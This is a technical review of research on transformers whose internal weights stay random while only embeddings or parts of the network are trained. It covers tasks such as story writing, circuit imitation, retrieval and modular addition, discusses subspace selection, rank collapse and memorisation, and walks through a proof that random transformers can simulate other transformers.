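Language requires both memorised facts, such as which words are verbs, and rules, such as closing an open quotation. Zhong and Andreas trained models with a 10,000-token vocabulary on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The loss is the average penalty on next-token predictions, so lower is better.

| Model | Width | Trained parameters | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
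|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random transformer | 512 | about 10 million | 2.64 | 7% |
| Fully trained transformer | 32 | about 0.7 million | roughly 2.64 | 7% |
| Best fully trained transformer | not stated | not stated | 1.35 | 26% |

The last column is e to the power of minus the loss, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens. Guessing evenly among 10,000 tokens would give a loss of 9.21.

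The comparison with the model of width 32 is less favourable to the random transformer than the parameter totals suggest. Nearly all of the smaller model's 0.7 million parameters are in its embedding and unembedding. If it has two layers, its internals have only about 25,000 parameters, whereas the two-layer random transformer has 6.3 million frozen ones. Training a very small set of internals therefore worked as well as having about 250 times as many random ones and an embedding and unembedding 16 times as wide.

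The stories are better than one might expect from the loss. In one prompt, a boy named Max has built a tall tower of blocks, and the text breaks off at "Suddenly". In one continuation by a random transformer, the tower falls down, Max hurts his knee, and he cries. The continuation stays on the subject and keeps using the right name, but it contains phrases like "Max are very bad" and the plot soon stops making sense. Zhong and Andreas describe the output as generally grammatical, with perhaps some narrative structure.

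Some of the story writing needs no computation in the frozen layers. The residual connection carries the current token's embedding to the unembedding, so the trained embedding and unembedding tables can together learn which words tend to follow which. Nearly even attention adds a blend of the preceding words, which may be enough to keep a story about Max's tower on topic. Removing the internals while keeping the same trained tables would show how much the random layers add, and making attention even would show how much depends on selecting particular words.

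Random transformers with two layers reached lower losses than those with four. Extra random layers may provide more ready-made circuits, but each one also transforms the signal in a way that training cannot correct afterwards.

### Copying another random transformer

It is hard to say how complicated a computation is needed to write stories or memorise random associations, so Zhong and Andreas designed a task, circuit imitation, in which they could control the complexity directly. They generated a small random transformer as the target, then trained only the embedding and unembedding of another random transformer to reproduce the target's output probabilities.

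The inputs were sequences of 40 tokens, chosen at random from a vocabulary of 512. The targets had two attention heads per layer and widths from 4 to 128. If $\tilde p$ is the target's probability for an output token *y*, and *p* is the copy's, training minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence averaged over inputs *x*:

$$\underset{E,\,U}{\arg\min}\ \ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y \tilde p(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\tilde p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x;\,E,F,U)}\right]$$

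The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. If the target gives two tokens 50% each and the copy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51.

An ordinary random transformer would make a poor target, because its attention is nearly even and its output changes little with the input. The researchers therefore multiplied the target's query and key weights by 10 and its MLP weights by 20, and scaled up its unembedding. Its outputs were then about as uncertain as an even choice among 18 to 20 tokens. They also varied with the input, with an average divergence between 0.8 and 3.3 depending on the target's width.

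A random transformer of width 512 could copy only much narrower targets. Its error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 16 to 32, and fully trained transformers did significantly better. (The paper says the targets have three layers, but its summary of the results seems to describe a three-layer model copying one-layer targets.) Zhong and Andreas infer that random transformers may only be able to learn computations that fit into a low-dimensional space. Here, that space has to be a few per cent of the random transformer's width.

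Wider targets also have more parameters. By the standard GPT-2 layout, a three-layer target has about 18,000 parameters at width 12 and about 72,000 at width 32. All of them are random numbers, so the copy has to store more arbitrary information as the target gets wider, much as in the memorisation task. The copy has about 545,000 trained parameters. At 0.41 bits each, they would hold about 220,000 bits, or about 3 bits for every parameter of the wider target. The 0.41 figure was measured at a different width and on a different task, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a shortage of storage could produce the same rise in error as a shortage of dimensions.

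Comparing a narrow target with many layers to a wide target with few layers and the same number of parameters could help distinguish between the two explanations.

### Subspace selection and how it was measured

Zhong and Andreas explain both the successes and the failures by subspace selection, the idea that training steers activity into a few directions in which the frozen layers already compute the target. This is easy when a task needs only a few directions, but it gets harder when the task needs many, because a random network is unlikely to compute the target in all of them at once.

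To test this, Zhong and Andreas fed randomly chosen inputs to the trained models and collected the hidden vectors after the embedding and after each layer. They then measured how much of the variance lay in the ten largest principal components and how much in the ten most variable neurons, by which they mean single entries of the hidden vector. If *C* is the covariance matrix of the hidden vectors and λ₁, λ₂, … are its eigenvalues from largest to smallest, the two measures are

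$$\text{component share}=\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_{10}}{\sum_i C_{ii}},\qquad \text{neuron share}=\frac{\text{sum of the ten largest } C_{ii}}{\sum_i C_{ii}}$$

If every hidden vector were a multiple of (1, 1, …, 1), a single principal component would hold all the variance, but ten of the 1,024 neurons would hold only about 1%. So when a few principal components hold a high share of the variance and a few neurons hold a low share, the activity occupies few directions, each spread over many neurons.

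| Task | Model | Components, after embedding | Components, after layer 1 | Components, after layer 2 | Neurons, range over the three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Random | 72.9% | 63.6% | 44.7% | 2.8–3.3% |
| | Fully trained | 42.0% | 21.5% | 13.8% | 1.6–3.8% |
| Decimal addition | Random | 55.1% | 72.7% | 63.5% | 2.0–3.9% |
| | Fully trained | 45.3% | 87.0% | 87.3% | 1.7–3.3% |
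| Retrieval | Random | 31.3% | 30.0% | 21.5% | 1.6–1.8% |
| | Fully trained | 35.5% | 83.5% | 47.7% | 1.5–5.2% |
| Parentheses | Random | 74.9% | 85.8% | 80.9% | 3.7–4.9% |
| | Fully trained | 72.0% | 99.4% | 98.2% | 2.9–18.0% |
| Memorisation (width 128) | Random | 27.5% | 27.5% | 24.7% | 9.7–9.9% |
| | Fully trained | 15.0% | 25.3% | 23.4% | 10.2–12.2% |

Modular addition fits the explanation best. The random transformer is much more concentrated than the fully trained one at every stage. Ten components would hold only about 10% of the variance among 199 unrelated random token vectors, so training clearly concentrated the embedding. Their share then falls from layer to layer, as one would expect if the frozen MLPs turn a few circle coordinates into many products.

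In the retrieval task, concentration after the first layer is 30.0% for the random transformer and 83.5% for the fully trained one. Decimal addition and parentheses show the same pattern with smaller gaps. So on three of the four tasks that random transformers solve, full training produces more concentrated hidden vectors after each layer. Concentration may still help a random transformer, but it is not specific to networks with frozen internals.

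On the tasks where it does badly, the random transformer also concentrates the variance of its hidden vectors in fewer dimensions than the fully trained one. In four-layer story models of width 512, ten components hold 31.7% of the variance after the last layer, against 17.6% with full training. Zhong and Andreas argue that the random models performed worse because they used fewer dimensions. The concentration could also be a result of the failure, since a network that can't tell its inputs apart will have less varied hidden vectors. On memorisation, the concentration after each layer differs by only one or two percentage points, which seems too little to explain an 18-fold difference in accuracy.

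Alternatively, random layers may concentrate activity regardless of what the embedding does. Dong and colleagues attribute the effect to rank collapse, in which hidden vectors for different tokens tend to become alike as depth grows. Taking the same measurements on random transformers before training would show how much of the concentration comes from training.

### How this differs from a sparse subnetwork

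The low neuron shares matter because of older research on useful circuits in random weights. Researchers leave the weights at their random values and search for a mask, a list of which weights to keep and which to set to zero. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Zhou, Lan and colleagues found masks that gave untrained networks 86% accuracy on handwritten digits and 41% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used gradient descent to learn a probability of keeping each weight, so the search for a mask is itself a kind of training.

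*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports the first masked random network to match a fully trained one. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, a masked random ResNet-50 did as well as a trained ResNet-34, a smaller network. These results led to the conjecture, described in *Slot Machines* (2021), that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that performs as well as a trained network with a given number of parameters.

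*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* proves that a larger random transformer can be pruned to approximate any given transformer. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) extends the theory to attention and offers it as a reason why random transformers improve with width, particularly when they are optimised by pruning.

Embedding-only training prunes none of the 25 million frozen weights in a width-1,024 model. It changes only the vectors that enter the frozen layers and the unembedding that reads the result. A mask on the same weights would involve 25 million separate yes-or-no choices, which could store far more information about a task than the 8,192 trained numbers that are enough for the parentheses task. The proofs about pruning therefore do not carry over directly, because they assume that training can choose which weights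 to keep.

Zhong and Andreas take the low neuron shares as evidence that random transformers do not work through sparse subnetworks. The shares support this for the entries of the hidden vectors, but that result is unsurprising. Gaussian random matrices have no preferred direction, so there is little reason for useful directions to line up with single entries. The measure also leaves out the 4,096 neurons inside each MLP and the individual weights, so a small part of the frozen network could still account for most of its performance.

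### What shares of variance can establish

A share of variance measures how large a part of the activity is, which can be very different from how much the answer depends on it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to report two properties of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned both perfectly. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) later reported that, in this experiment, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance just before the output and the hard one for about 5%.

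When the researchers kept only the two largest principal components, the network's answers were still perfect on the easy property but fell to chance on the hard one, and stayed there until the researchers kept at least four. The hard property is a sum modulo 2, which is related to modular addition, so the random transformer's important calculation could likewise take place in the smaller components. The ten largest leave out 27.1% of the variance in the embedding and 55.3% after the second layer.

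*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) gives a starker example from GPT-2. After an early layer, two of the 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance. Keeping only eight dimensions, which hold about 95% of the variance, raised the model's perplexity to 3,441, meaning it predicted text about as well as an even guess among 3,441 tokens. The paper's explanation is that a direction's importance is its variance multiplied by how strongly the output responds to it, and principal components measure only the variance.

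Researchers could test subspace selection by intervening after the first layer of a random transformer trained on modular addition. One run would keep only the ten largest components, and a second would remove those ten and keep the rest. Subspace selection predicts that the network will still add in the first run but fail in the second. Ten randomly chosen directions would serve as a control, as in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026). In that study, probes could read nesting depth from the hidden vectors of trained transformers, but the tests showed that the depth signal was not causally necessary.

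*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) projected the keys and queries of transformers trained on balanced parentheses onto their main directions, and found that the simplified models matched the originals less closely on inputs unlike the training data. A random transformer reduced to ten directions might likewise pass on typical strings of parentheses but fail on rare ones, such as long strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and a single early error, so the test should include rare strings too.

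A test on retrieval would have to vary the number of directions. The network would probably fail with only ten components, because they hold so little of the variance. That failure would not count against subspace selection if the network recovered with 60 or 100, which is still a small part of 1,024. If it needed several hundred, subspace selection would no longer fit as an explanation for retrieval, which random transformers solve perfectly.

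## Freezing only the attention or only the MLPs

In a random transformer, both the attention and the MLPs are frozen, so its failures at memorising and story writing do not show which of the two needed training. In the September 2025 version of their preprint, Dong and colleagues separate the effects by freezing one at a time. They train the embedding, the unembedding and a large part of the internals in all their models.

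### Frozen-QK, Frozen-MLP and MixiT

The starting point is a decoder-only transformer of the Llama type. Unlike GPT-2, it does not add a position vector to each token. It rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so that attention scores reflect the distance between two tokens. Its MLPs are gated, which means that they pass the input through two matrices in parallel and multiply the results entry by entry:

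$$\text{MLP}(h) = W^D\left(\phi(W^G h)\odot W^U h\right)$$

Frozen-QK keeps the query and key matrices at their random starting values and trains everything else, including the value matrices and the MLPs. Frozen-MLP keeps the three MLP matrices at their starting values and trains all of the attention. In a layer of this design, the query and key matrices hold about an eighth of the weights and the MLP holds three quarters, so Frozen-QK is a much milder restriction than Frozen-MLP.

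MixiT, short for Mixing Transformer, has no queries or keys. Each attention head mixes the tokens with a fixed matrix:

$$\text{Attn}(h) = W^v h\left(I + W^M - \bar W^M\right)$$

Here *h* has one column per token. The identity matrix *I* keeps each token's own vector, and *W*ᴹ is a random matrix with an entry for every pair of positions. The last term subtracts the average of each column, so that each position's weights over the sequence add up to 1. Softmax weights also add up to 1, but MixiT's can be negative. Training changes the value matrix *W*ᵛ but not *W*ᴹ. MixiT uses trained position embeddings because it has no queries and keys to rotate.

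The random weights have variance 1/(*nm*) for width *n* and sequence length *m*. At a width of 1,024 and a length of 61, each position keeps its own vector with a weight of about 1 and adds every other vector with a weight of about ±0.004. Training can still use these small contributions because each head has its own random matrix. If two heads have the same value matrix and the model subtracts one head's output from the other's, the identity parts cancel and leave only a random mixture of the tokens.

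### Retrieval with and without matching

The retrieval task again has up to 30 marker-value pairs followed by a query. Unlike in Zhong and Andreas's version, the query has the same token number as the marker in the list, which makes the task harder because a single embedding has to serve for both. The training set is also smaller, with 40,000 sequences compared with their ten million.

Dong and colleagues added a multi-hop version. In the sequence "a d c a d a", the last token is a, and the previous a was followed by d, so one hop leads to d. The d before that one was followed by c, so two hops lead to c. The models had five layers, and the task used sequences of 100 tokens and up to 16 hops.

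| Task | Fully trained | Frozen-MLP | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 100% | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| Multi-hop retrieval | 99.99% | 99.89% | 96.73% | 48.58% |

MixiT's 11.24% is worse than picking one of the listed values at random, which would score about 14%. Its 48.58% on the multi-hop task doesn't necessarily mean that it follows any hops, since guessing can do quite well if the sequences contain few different tokens.

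The attention maps of Frozen-QK show the two steps of an induction head, as do those of the wholly frozen model. But in Frozen-QK, training could also adjust the first layer's value matrices and MLP, and so change the input to the second layer's frozen key matrices. That probably explains how one embedding can serve as both a marker and a query.

Dong and colleagues conclude that the transformer architecture has a built-in bias towards forming specialised circuits. The retrieval results support the narrower claim that the query and key matrices don't need to be trained as long as the weights around them are. As the lists get longer, Frozen-QK's accuracy falls sooner than that of the fully trained model or Frozen-MLP.

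MixiT cannot form an induction head because its attention weights do not depend on the tokens. In the running example "a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b", the final position has to retrieve the 2 from position 4. If the last token were c, it would have to retrieve the 3 from position 6. MixiT's weights on positions 4 and 6 are the same in both cases, so the final position mixes information from these positions in the same proportions whether its token is b or c.

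The paper makes this argument mathematically. With fixed weights, attention's output is a linear function of its input, and an induction head is not linear, so MixiT "cannot be a universal approximator". This is right about the attention layer but too strong for the whole model, which also has trained MLPs. A blend with a different random weight for each position generally still determines the whole sequence, and a large enough MLP could in principle work out the answer from it. But the MLP would have to do this for an enormous number of different lists after training on 40,000 examples, which suggests that MixiT's failure is a practical limit rather than an impossibility.

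### Addition through a fixed mixture

On tasks where the model knows in advance where to look, MixiT does as well as the others.

| Task | Fully trained | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal addition | 98.58% | 100% | 100% |
| Modular addition | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Parenthesis balancing | 95.80% | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 90.55% | 90.86% | 92.56% |

In modular addition the two numbers are always in the same two places. In ten-digit addition, the digits that belong together are always the same distance apart. A fixed mixture is enough for both, even a random one, because trained weights can undo the randomness. Suppose that one head delivers 0.3*x* + 0.5*y* and another delivers −0.2*x* + 0.4*y*, where *x* and *y* are the digits to add. Call these outputs *u* and *v*. Then

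$$x + y = \frac{0.6\,u - 0.2\,v}{0.22}$$

for any two digits. The coefficients depend only on the frozen weights, so training can learn them once and use them for every input.

Separating more digits takes more heads. When the model must produce the last digit of a ten-digit sum, the sequence contains about 30 digits, so a single layer needs about 30 different mixtures to recover them all. This estimate is not from the paper, and several layers can partly make up for missing heads, but it is consistent with the results. At a width of 512, MixiT scored 34.70% on decimal addition with 16 heads, while the best configuration, with 64 heads and eight layers, scored 100%. Adding heads eventually stops helping because they share the width. With 64 heads, each has 8 entries to describe a digit, and with 256, each has only 2.

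The modular addition score may reflect memorisation. Dong and colleagues used a modulus of 599 and sampled 40,000 of the 358,801 possible pairs, about 11%. Their description of the task does not mention held-out pairs, and a model of this size could memorise 40,000 associations. They do report testing decimal addition on 4,000 new sums.

They suggest using MixiT as a test: if it does well on a task, the task does not require attention that responds to context. Failure is less informative, since testing decimal addition with a 16-head MixiT would have led to the wrong conclusion.

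### Language modelling

Dong and colleagues trained language models on Wikipedia articles (Wikitext-103) and educational web pages (Fineweb-edu). The scores are log perplexity, so lower is better, and the perplexities in brackets are e raised to the score.

| Data set | Fully trained | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext-103 | 2.78 (16) | 3.07 (22) | 3.73 (42) |
| Fineweb-edu | 3.05 (21) | 3.16 (24) | 4.08 (59) |

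Frozen-QK's perplexity is about 12% higher than the fully trained model's on Fineweb-edu and 34% higher on Wikitext, so the paper's description of it as "surprisingly close" fits the first dataset better than the second. Frozen-QK also processes 24% more training examples per second, so these gaps would be slightly smaller if both models trained for the same amount of time.

The gap between Frozen-QK and MixiT is larger on both data sets. Predicting text evidently benefits a lot from attention that depends on the input, and much less from training the matrices that produce it. Frozen-MLP has no corresponding score, so these experiments cannot show whether frozen MLPs were the main reason random transformers wrote poor stories.

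### A universality theorem for random attention

Dong and colleagues also state a theorem that Frozen-QK, with one layer of attention and an MLP, can approximate any function from one sequence of vectors to another as closely as desired if three conditions hold, even though its query and key matrices are random and frozen. The function must be causal, so that each output depends only on inputs up to its own position. It must also be continuous, so that small changes in the input produce small changes in the output, and the inputs must stay within a bounded region.

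The value matrices and the MLP remain trainable, and the layer may have as many heads as it needs. The theorem does not specify how many that is or show that training would find the right weights. In *What can a Single Attention Layer Learn?*, Fu, Guo and colleagues study learning and generalisation for a single attention layer in a similar random-feature setting, with ReLU in place of the softmax.

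The proof treats every frozen head as a random feature of the input:

$$g_i(t) = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha^{(i)}_{tj}\, h_j$$

Here *h*ⱼ is the vector at position *j*, and α is the softmax weight that head *i* gives *h*ⱼ at position *t*. α depends on the input and on the head's random query and key matrices.

The proof then combines two earlier results, that ordinary transformers can approximate any function of this kind and that enough random features can replace carefully chosen ones. The conclusion is that weighted sums of the *g*ᵢ are already enough, and that the trained MLP only adds to what the layer can do.

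That inference does not hold as written. The first token can attend only to itself, so every head returns its vector unchanged, whatever the head's random matrices are. Adding up copies of that vector cannot produce even a simple nonlinear function, such as the square of an entry. The formula also contains no information about positions, so swapping two earlier tokens would not change the result at the last position.

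Both gaps look repairable, since the real model has position information and a nonlinear MLP. But a repaired proof would have to rely on the MLP for the nonlinear part, and random attention would then mainly supply enough information about the sequence. The theorem therefore helps explain Frozen-QK's good results without showing that the random weights contain anything resembling an algorithm.

### Memorisation suffers most from frozen MLPs

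Dong and colleagues repeated the memorisation test of Zhong and Andreas, with 262,144 random associations of 9 bits each. They gave every model two layers and trained it for 10,000 steps.

| Model | Trained parameters | Associations correct | Bits per trained parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 790,400 | 100% | 2.98 |
| Frozen-QK | 724,352 | 69% | 2.25 |
| MixiT | 724,736 | 67% | 2.18 |
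| Frozen-MLP | 394,880 | 19% | 1.13 |

(One sentence in the paper's text swaps the figures for Frozen-QK and Frozen-MLP. The accuracies and parameter totals confirm the table.)

Freezing the MLPs removes half of the trainable parameters. If the remaining parameters had stored 2.98 bits each, Frozen-MLP would have memorised about 50% of the associations instead of 19%. The true shortfall may be larger, because the fully trained model memorised every association and might have been able to store more.

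The parameter totals imply a width of 128, the same as in the earlier test, where the random transformer memorised 4.53%. Training the attention as well as the embeddings seems to have raised that to 19%, though the two models also differ in architecture and training.

MixiT and Frozen-QK perform almost equally well. Each input is a pair of integers in fixed places, so the model does not need attention to find them, and Frozen-QK's input-dependent random attention has little advantage over MixiT's fixed random attention. Training the query and key matrices, however, raises accuracy from 69% to 100%. Those matrices and their biases contain only 66,048 parameters, and the gain amounts to about 731,000 bits, or 11 bits per parameter, which is several times what a parameter usually stores. Trained attention must therefore help the rest of the network store more, which agrees with the authors'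 view that attention and MLPs collaborate on memorisation. It may also help the network learn faster, since 10,000 steps may not have been enough for the other models to reach their limits.

### Rank collapse and depth

Rank collapse, in which the hidden vectors of different tokens become alike with depth, comes from averaging. Suppose attention replaces two vectors *x* and *y* with 0.6*x* + 0.4*y* and 0.4*x* + 0.6*y*. Each such layer shrinks the difference between them to a fifth of its size, so after five layers only about 0.03% of it remains. Residual connections slow the collapse by carrying the old vectors forward, but they do not necessarily stop it. A random transformer is prone to rank collapse because its untrained attention is close to an even average.

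MixiT's formula is meant to prevent this. Each vector keeps its own content with a weight of about 1, and the contributions from other tokens have random signs, so they do not pull all the vectors in one direction. Dong and colleagues prove that in a stack of such attention layers, the similarities between tokens stay well behaved as width and depth grow in proportion. The proof covers the network before training and leaves out the MLPs.

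They then trained models of different depths on decimal addition.

| Layers | 2 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random transformer | 100% | 23.53% | 22.88% |
| MixiT | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The deeper random transformers did no better than the models with nearly even attention in the earlier experiments on this task, which scored about 26%. Their embeddings apparently could no longer control which digits reached the later layers. Rank collapse is a likely reason, but this comparison cannot establish it, because MixiT's value matrices and MLPs are trained and can compensate at every layer. In the random transformer, nothing between the embedding and the unembedding is trained. A fairer test would give the random transformer MixiT's fixed attention matrices while keeping all of its attention and MLP weights frozen.

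Dong and colleagues got more direct evidence from the Wikitext models by measuring the average covariance between the final hidden vectors of different tokens in the same text.

| Layers | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random transformer | 0.00218 | 0.01450 | 0.02075 | 0.01946 | 0.05438 |
| MixiT | 0.00088 | 0.00260 | 0.00210 | 0.00154 | 0.00104 |

In the random transformer, the covariance rises 25-fold between 2 and 32 layers, though not quite steadily, while in MixiT it stays low. But covariance also depends on the length of the vectors, so if deeper models have longer vectors, it grows even when their directions do not become more alike. Cosine similarity would avoid this problem.

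The paper also offers rank collapse as an explanation of subspace selection, the steering of activity into a few useful directions. Collapse should make activity more concentrated with depth, but Zhong and Andreas's measurements don't show this pattern. They found strong concentration in models with only two layers, where collapse has had little chance to develop. On modular addition, concentration is greatest right after the embedding, before the vectors have passed through any random layer, and then falls with each layer. In their four-layer story models, the ten largest components hold 43.0% of the variance after the embedding, 30.2% after the first layer, and about 32% from then on.

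The share rises between the embedding and the first layer only on decimal addition and parenthesis balancing, and on both tasks it falls again after the second layer. The concentration is already present in the trained embeddings, so rank collapse does not explain it in the shallow models that succeed. Rank collapse may well explain why extra random layers hurt, including in story writing, where two layers worked better than four.

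### When a frozen MLP fails at modular addition

Dong and colleagues report no score for Frozen-MLP on either kind of addition. In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) tested one kind, addition modulo 113, in small one-layer transformers. They froze either the whole attention block or the whole MLP at random values and trained the rest. They tried an ordinary (dense) MLP, a gated one, and mixtures of experts, which send each token to one of four smaller MLPs. The table shows the mean over five runs, and the standard deviation where they report one.

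| Type of MLP | Attention frozen | MLP frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100% | 3.9% ± 3.8 |
| Gated | 100% | 58.5% ± 46.4 |
| Mixture of experts | 99.8% | 1.6% ± 1.2 |
| Mixture of gated experts | 83.5% ± 23.4 | 40.5% ± 44.7 |

The model can still solve the task with random attention, as expected, since the task only needs the sum of two vectors. The 3.9% for a frozen dense MLP is more surprising, because that model's embedding, unembedding and attention are all trainable, yet it scores barely above the 0.9% expected from guessing. Zhong and Andreas's random transformer scored 100% even though its attention was frozen too.

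| | Wholly frozen internals | Frozen dense MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 1 |
| Width | 1,024 | 128 |
| Neurons per MLP | 4,096 | 512 |
| Modulus | 199 | 113 |
| Pairs in training | about 37,600 (95%) | about 3,800 (30%) |
| Layer normalisation | yes | no |
| Test accuracy | 100% | 3.9% |

So the model with fewer trainable parts had eight times the width, sixteen times as many random neurons in total, and ten times as many training pairs. Any of these differences could matter. More neurons provide more random products that the unembedding can use, and more training pairs make pure memorisation less likely. The extra data cannot be enough by itself, because Zhong and Andreas also used 95% of the pairs when they trained only the unembedding, and that model scored no better than chance.

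The dense model was also hard to train without freezing. When Smithline and Mascioli trained all its weights, only 12 of 20 runs reached 99% test accuracy within the limit of 40,000 passes through the data, and half of those 12 needed more than about 26,000. If a frozen MLP succeeded just as often, five failures in a row would have a probability of about 1%, so freezing probably made training harder, though it may only have slowed learning. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, cut the typical time for the fully trained model to about 2,100 passes. These experiments don't show whether it would also help the frozen model succeed.

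On their other two tasks, freezing the MLP did little harm. Accuracy on adding 7 to a three-digit number was 100% with either part frozen, but the task has only 1,000 possible inputs, all of which occur in training, so memorising them is enough. Accuracy on counting how often each token occurs in a list of ten was between 94% and 99%, and this task was tested on new lists.

The frozen gated MLP's results give a clue about what the frozen dense MLP lacks. Their mean of 58.5%, with a standard deviation of 46.4 points, suggests that some runs succeeded almost completely and others failed. Modular addition needs products of coordinates. A random dense neuron supplies these only weakly when its inputs are small, because GELU is then nearly linear. Smithline and Mascioli's models have no layer normalisation to keep the inputs at a fixed size, and their strong weight decay, a penalty that shrinks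 trained weights, pushes the embeddings towards small values.

A gated neuron multiplies two random mixtures of its inputs. If *u* and *v* are the two mixtures and *u* is small, the neuron's output is

$$\text{GELU}(u)\,v \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,u\,v$$

so the product is the main term whatever the scale. Smithline and Mascioli likewise suggest that the random gated projection occasionally gives attention a basis it can exploit. Gating is a property of the architecture and not of a particular draw of weights, although the wide spread between runs means that the draw, or the luck of training, still matters at this size.

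## The proof that random transformers can simulate others

Liu and colleagues also prove that, with probability 1, a wide enough random transformer can exactly reproduce any transformer in a given class if it has a suitable embedding. Unlike the experiments so far, which show what particular random transformers learned to do, the proof concerns what a random transformer could do with the best possible embedding, whether or not training would find it. The transformers in the main theorem have attention layers but no MLPs, residual connections or layer normalisation.

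### What "universal" means

Four numbers define a class of target transformers: the number of heads per layer (*H*), the number of layers (*L*), the size of each head (*d*), and the size of the input and output vectors (*v*). In the experiments, each token is represented by a vector with a 1 in that token's position and zeros elsewhere, so *v* is the size of the vocabulary.

Let *F* be a set of fixed internals with the same number of heads and layers and the same head size, but a larger width *m*, and let *U* be a fixed unembedding. The model is a fixed universal transformer for the class if, for every target *T*, there is an embedding *E* such that

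$$F(XE)\,U = T(X)\qquad\text{for every input } X \text{ of any length}$$

Liu and colleagues compare this to a universal Turing machine, a single machine that can imitate any other when given a description of that machine as input. Here the embedding contains the description.

Universal approximation, the subject of Dong and colleagues' theorem about random attention, is a different property because the network's size and weights can vary with the function. In their theorem, the value matrices and the MLP still depend on the function. A fixed universal transformer has the same internals for every target and matches each target exactly, but the targets are more limited. The simulation theorem does not imply that the random transformer can solve a task that no transformer in the class can solve.

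Universal approximation is also possible without changing any of the random weights. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, study a transformer with one attention layer and one head, whose embedding and readout are also random. They place a soft prompt, a series of freely chosen vectors, in front of the input. Each vector represents an example point and the target function's value there. They choose the vectors so that the attention weights fall off with the distance between the input and each example point. The output is then a weighted average of the values at nearby points, as in kernel regression, a standard statistical method.

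The approximation improves as the prompt gets longer. For a function that does not change too abruptly on a two-dimensional surface, the error bound is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompt vectors, so halving the bound takes about four times as many vectors. The prompt contains samples of the function, whereas the embedding in Liu and colleagues' theorem encodes another transformer's weights.

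The name "universal transformer" also has an older meaning. *Universal Transformers* (2018), by Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues, introduced an architecture that applies the same layer repeatedly and can learn when to stop. All of its weights are trained, and "universal" refers to its ability to carry out general computation. The two ideas can overlap, because Liu and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem in which the fixed model uses the same random weights in every layer and can still reproduce targets whose layers all differ.

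### The proof for one layer and one head

Write *W* for the target's matrices and *R* for the random ones. With one layer and one head, the two models compute

$$T(X)=\text{softmax}\!\left(XW_Q\,(XW_K)^\top\right)X\,W_VW_O$$

$$F(XE)\,U=\text{softmax}\!\left(XER_Q\,(XER_K)^\top\right)X\,ER_VU$$

The formulas match term by term if the embedding satisfies three equations:

$$ER_Q=W_Q,\qquad ER_K=W_K,\qquad ER_VU=W_VW_O$$

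The first two equations give both models the same queries and keys, and therefore the same attention weights. The third makes both models process the vectors they attend to in the same way. The equations are linear in *E*, even though softmax is nonlinear, because *E* is only multiplied by known matrices in them.

Placing the matrices side by side turns the three equations into one:

$$E\,R_{\text{all}}=W_{\text{all}},\qquad R_{\text{all}}=[\,R_Q\;\;R_K\;\;R_VU\,],\qquad W_{\text{all}}=[\,W_Q\;\;W_K\;\;W_VW_O\,]$$

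Each row of *E* is the embedding of one token and has *m* adjustable entries. The equation specifies the row's dot product with each of the 2*d* + *v* columns of *R*<sub>all</sub>.

A case with two entries and two columns shows when this is possible. Suppose the columns are (1, 1) and (1, −2), and the dot products have to be 5 and −1. The embedding (3, 2) works, since 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 − 4 = −1. If the second column were (2, 2), its dot product would always be twice the first, so the pair 5 and −1 would be impossible. In general, any set of dot products is possible if no column is a combination of the others, which means that *R*<sub>all</sub> has full column rank. This requires a width of at least 2*d* + *v*. One solution is then

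$$E=W_{\text{all}}\,(R_{\text{all}}^\top R_{\text{all}})^{-1}R_{\text{all}}^\top$$

Multiplying this by *R*<sub>all</sub> gives back *W*<sub>all</sub>.

It remains to show that random matrices have full column rank. Choosing as many rows of *R*<sub>all</sub> as it has columns gives a square matrix, whose columns are independent exactly when its determinant is not zero. For a two-by-two matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *e*), the determinant is *ae* − *bc*. Once *a*, *b* and *c* are drawn, and *a* is not zero, the determinant is zero only if *e* equals *bc*/*a*. A draw from a continuous distribution such as the Gaussian has probability zero of equaling that number.

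The full matrix needs more care because some of its columns are products of random matrices and are not drawn independently. The structure of these products could in principle make the determinant zero for every draw. Liu and colleagues rule this out by giving one set of weights, each either zero or one, for which the determinant is nonzero. Since the determinant is a polynomial in the random weights and is nonzero for at least one choice of them, a random draw makes it zero with probability zero.

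The rank depends only on the random weights, so one draw of them works for every target in the class, and only the embedding has to change.

### Adding depth

In a deeper network, the embedding has to control layers that it reaches only through other random layers. After the first layer, the vector at each position is a sum of contributions from all the heads, and each contribution has passed through a different value matrix. For the second layer's queries to match the target's, the embedding has to satisfy

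$$E\,R_V^{1,h}R_Q^{2,g}=W_V^{1,h}W_O^{1,h}W_Q^{2,g}$$

for every first-layer head *h* and every second-layer head *g*. The keys need the same number of equations. If the first layer's attention weights already match, these equations make the second layer's match too, and the argument continues layer by layer.

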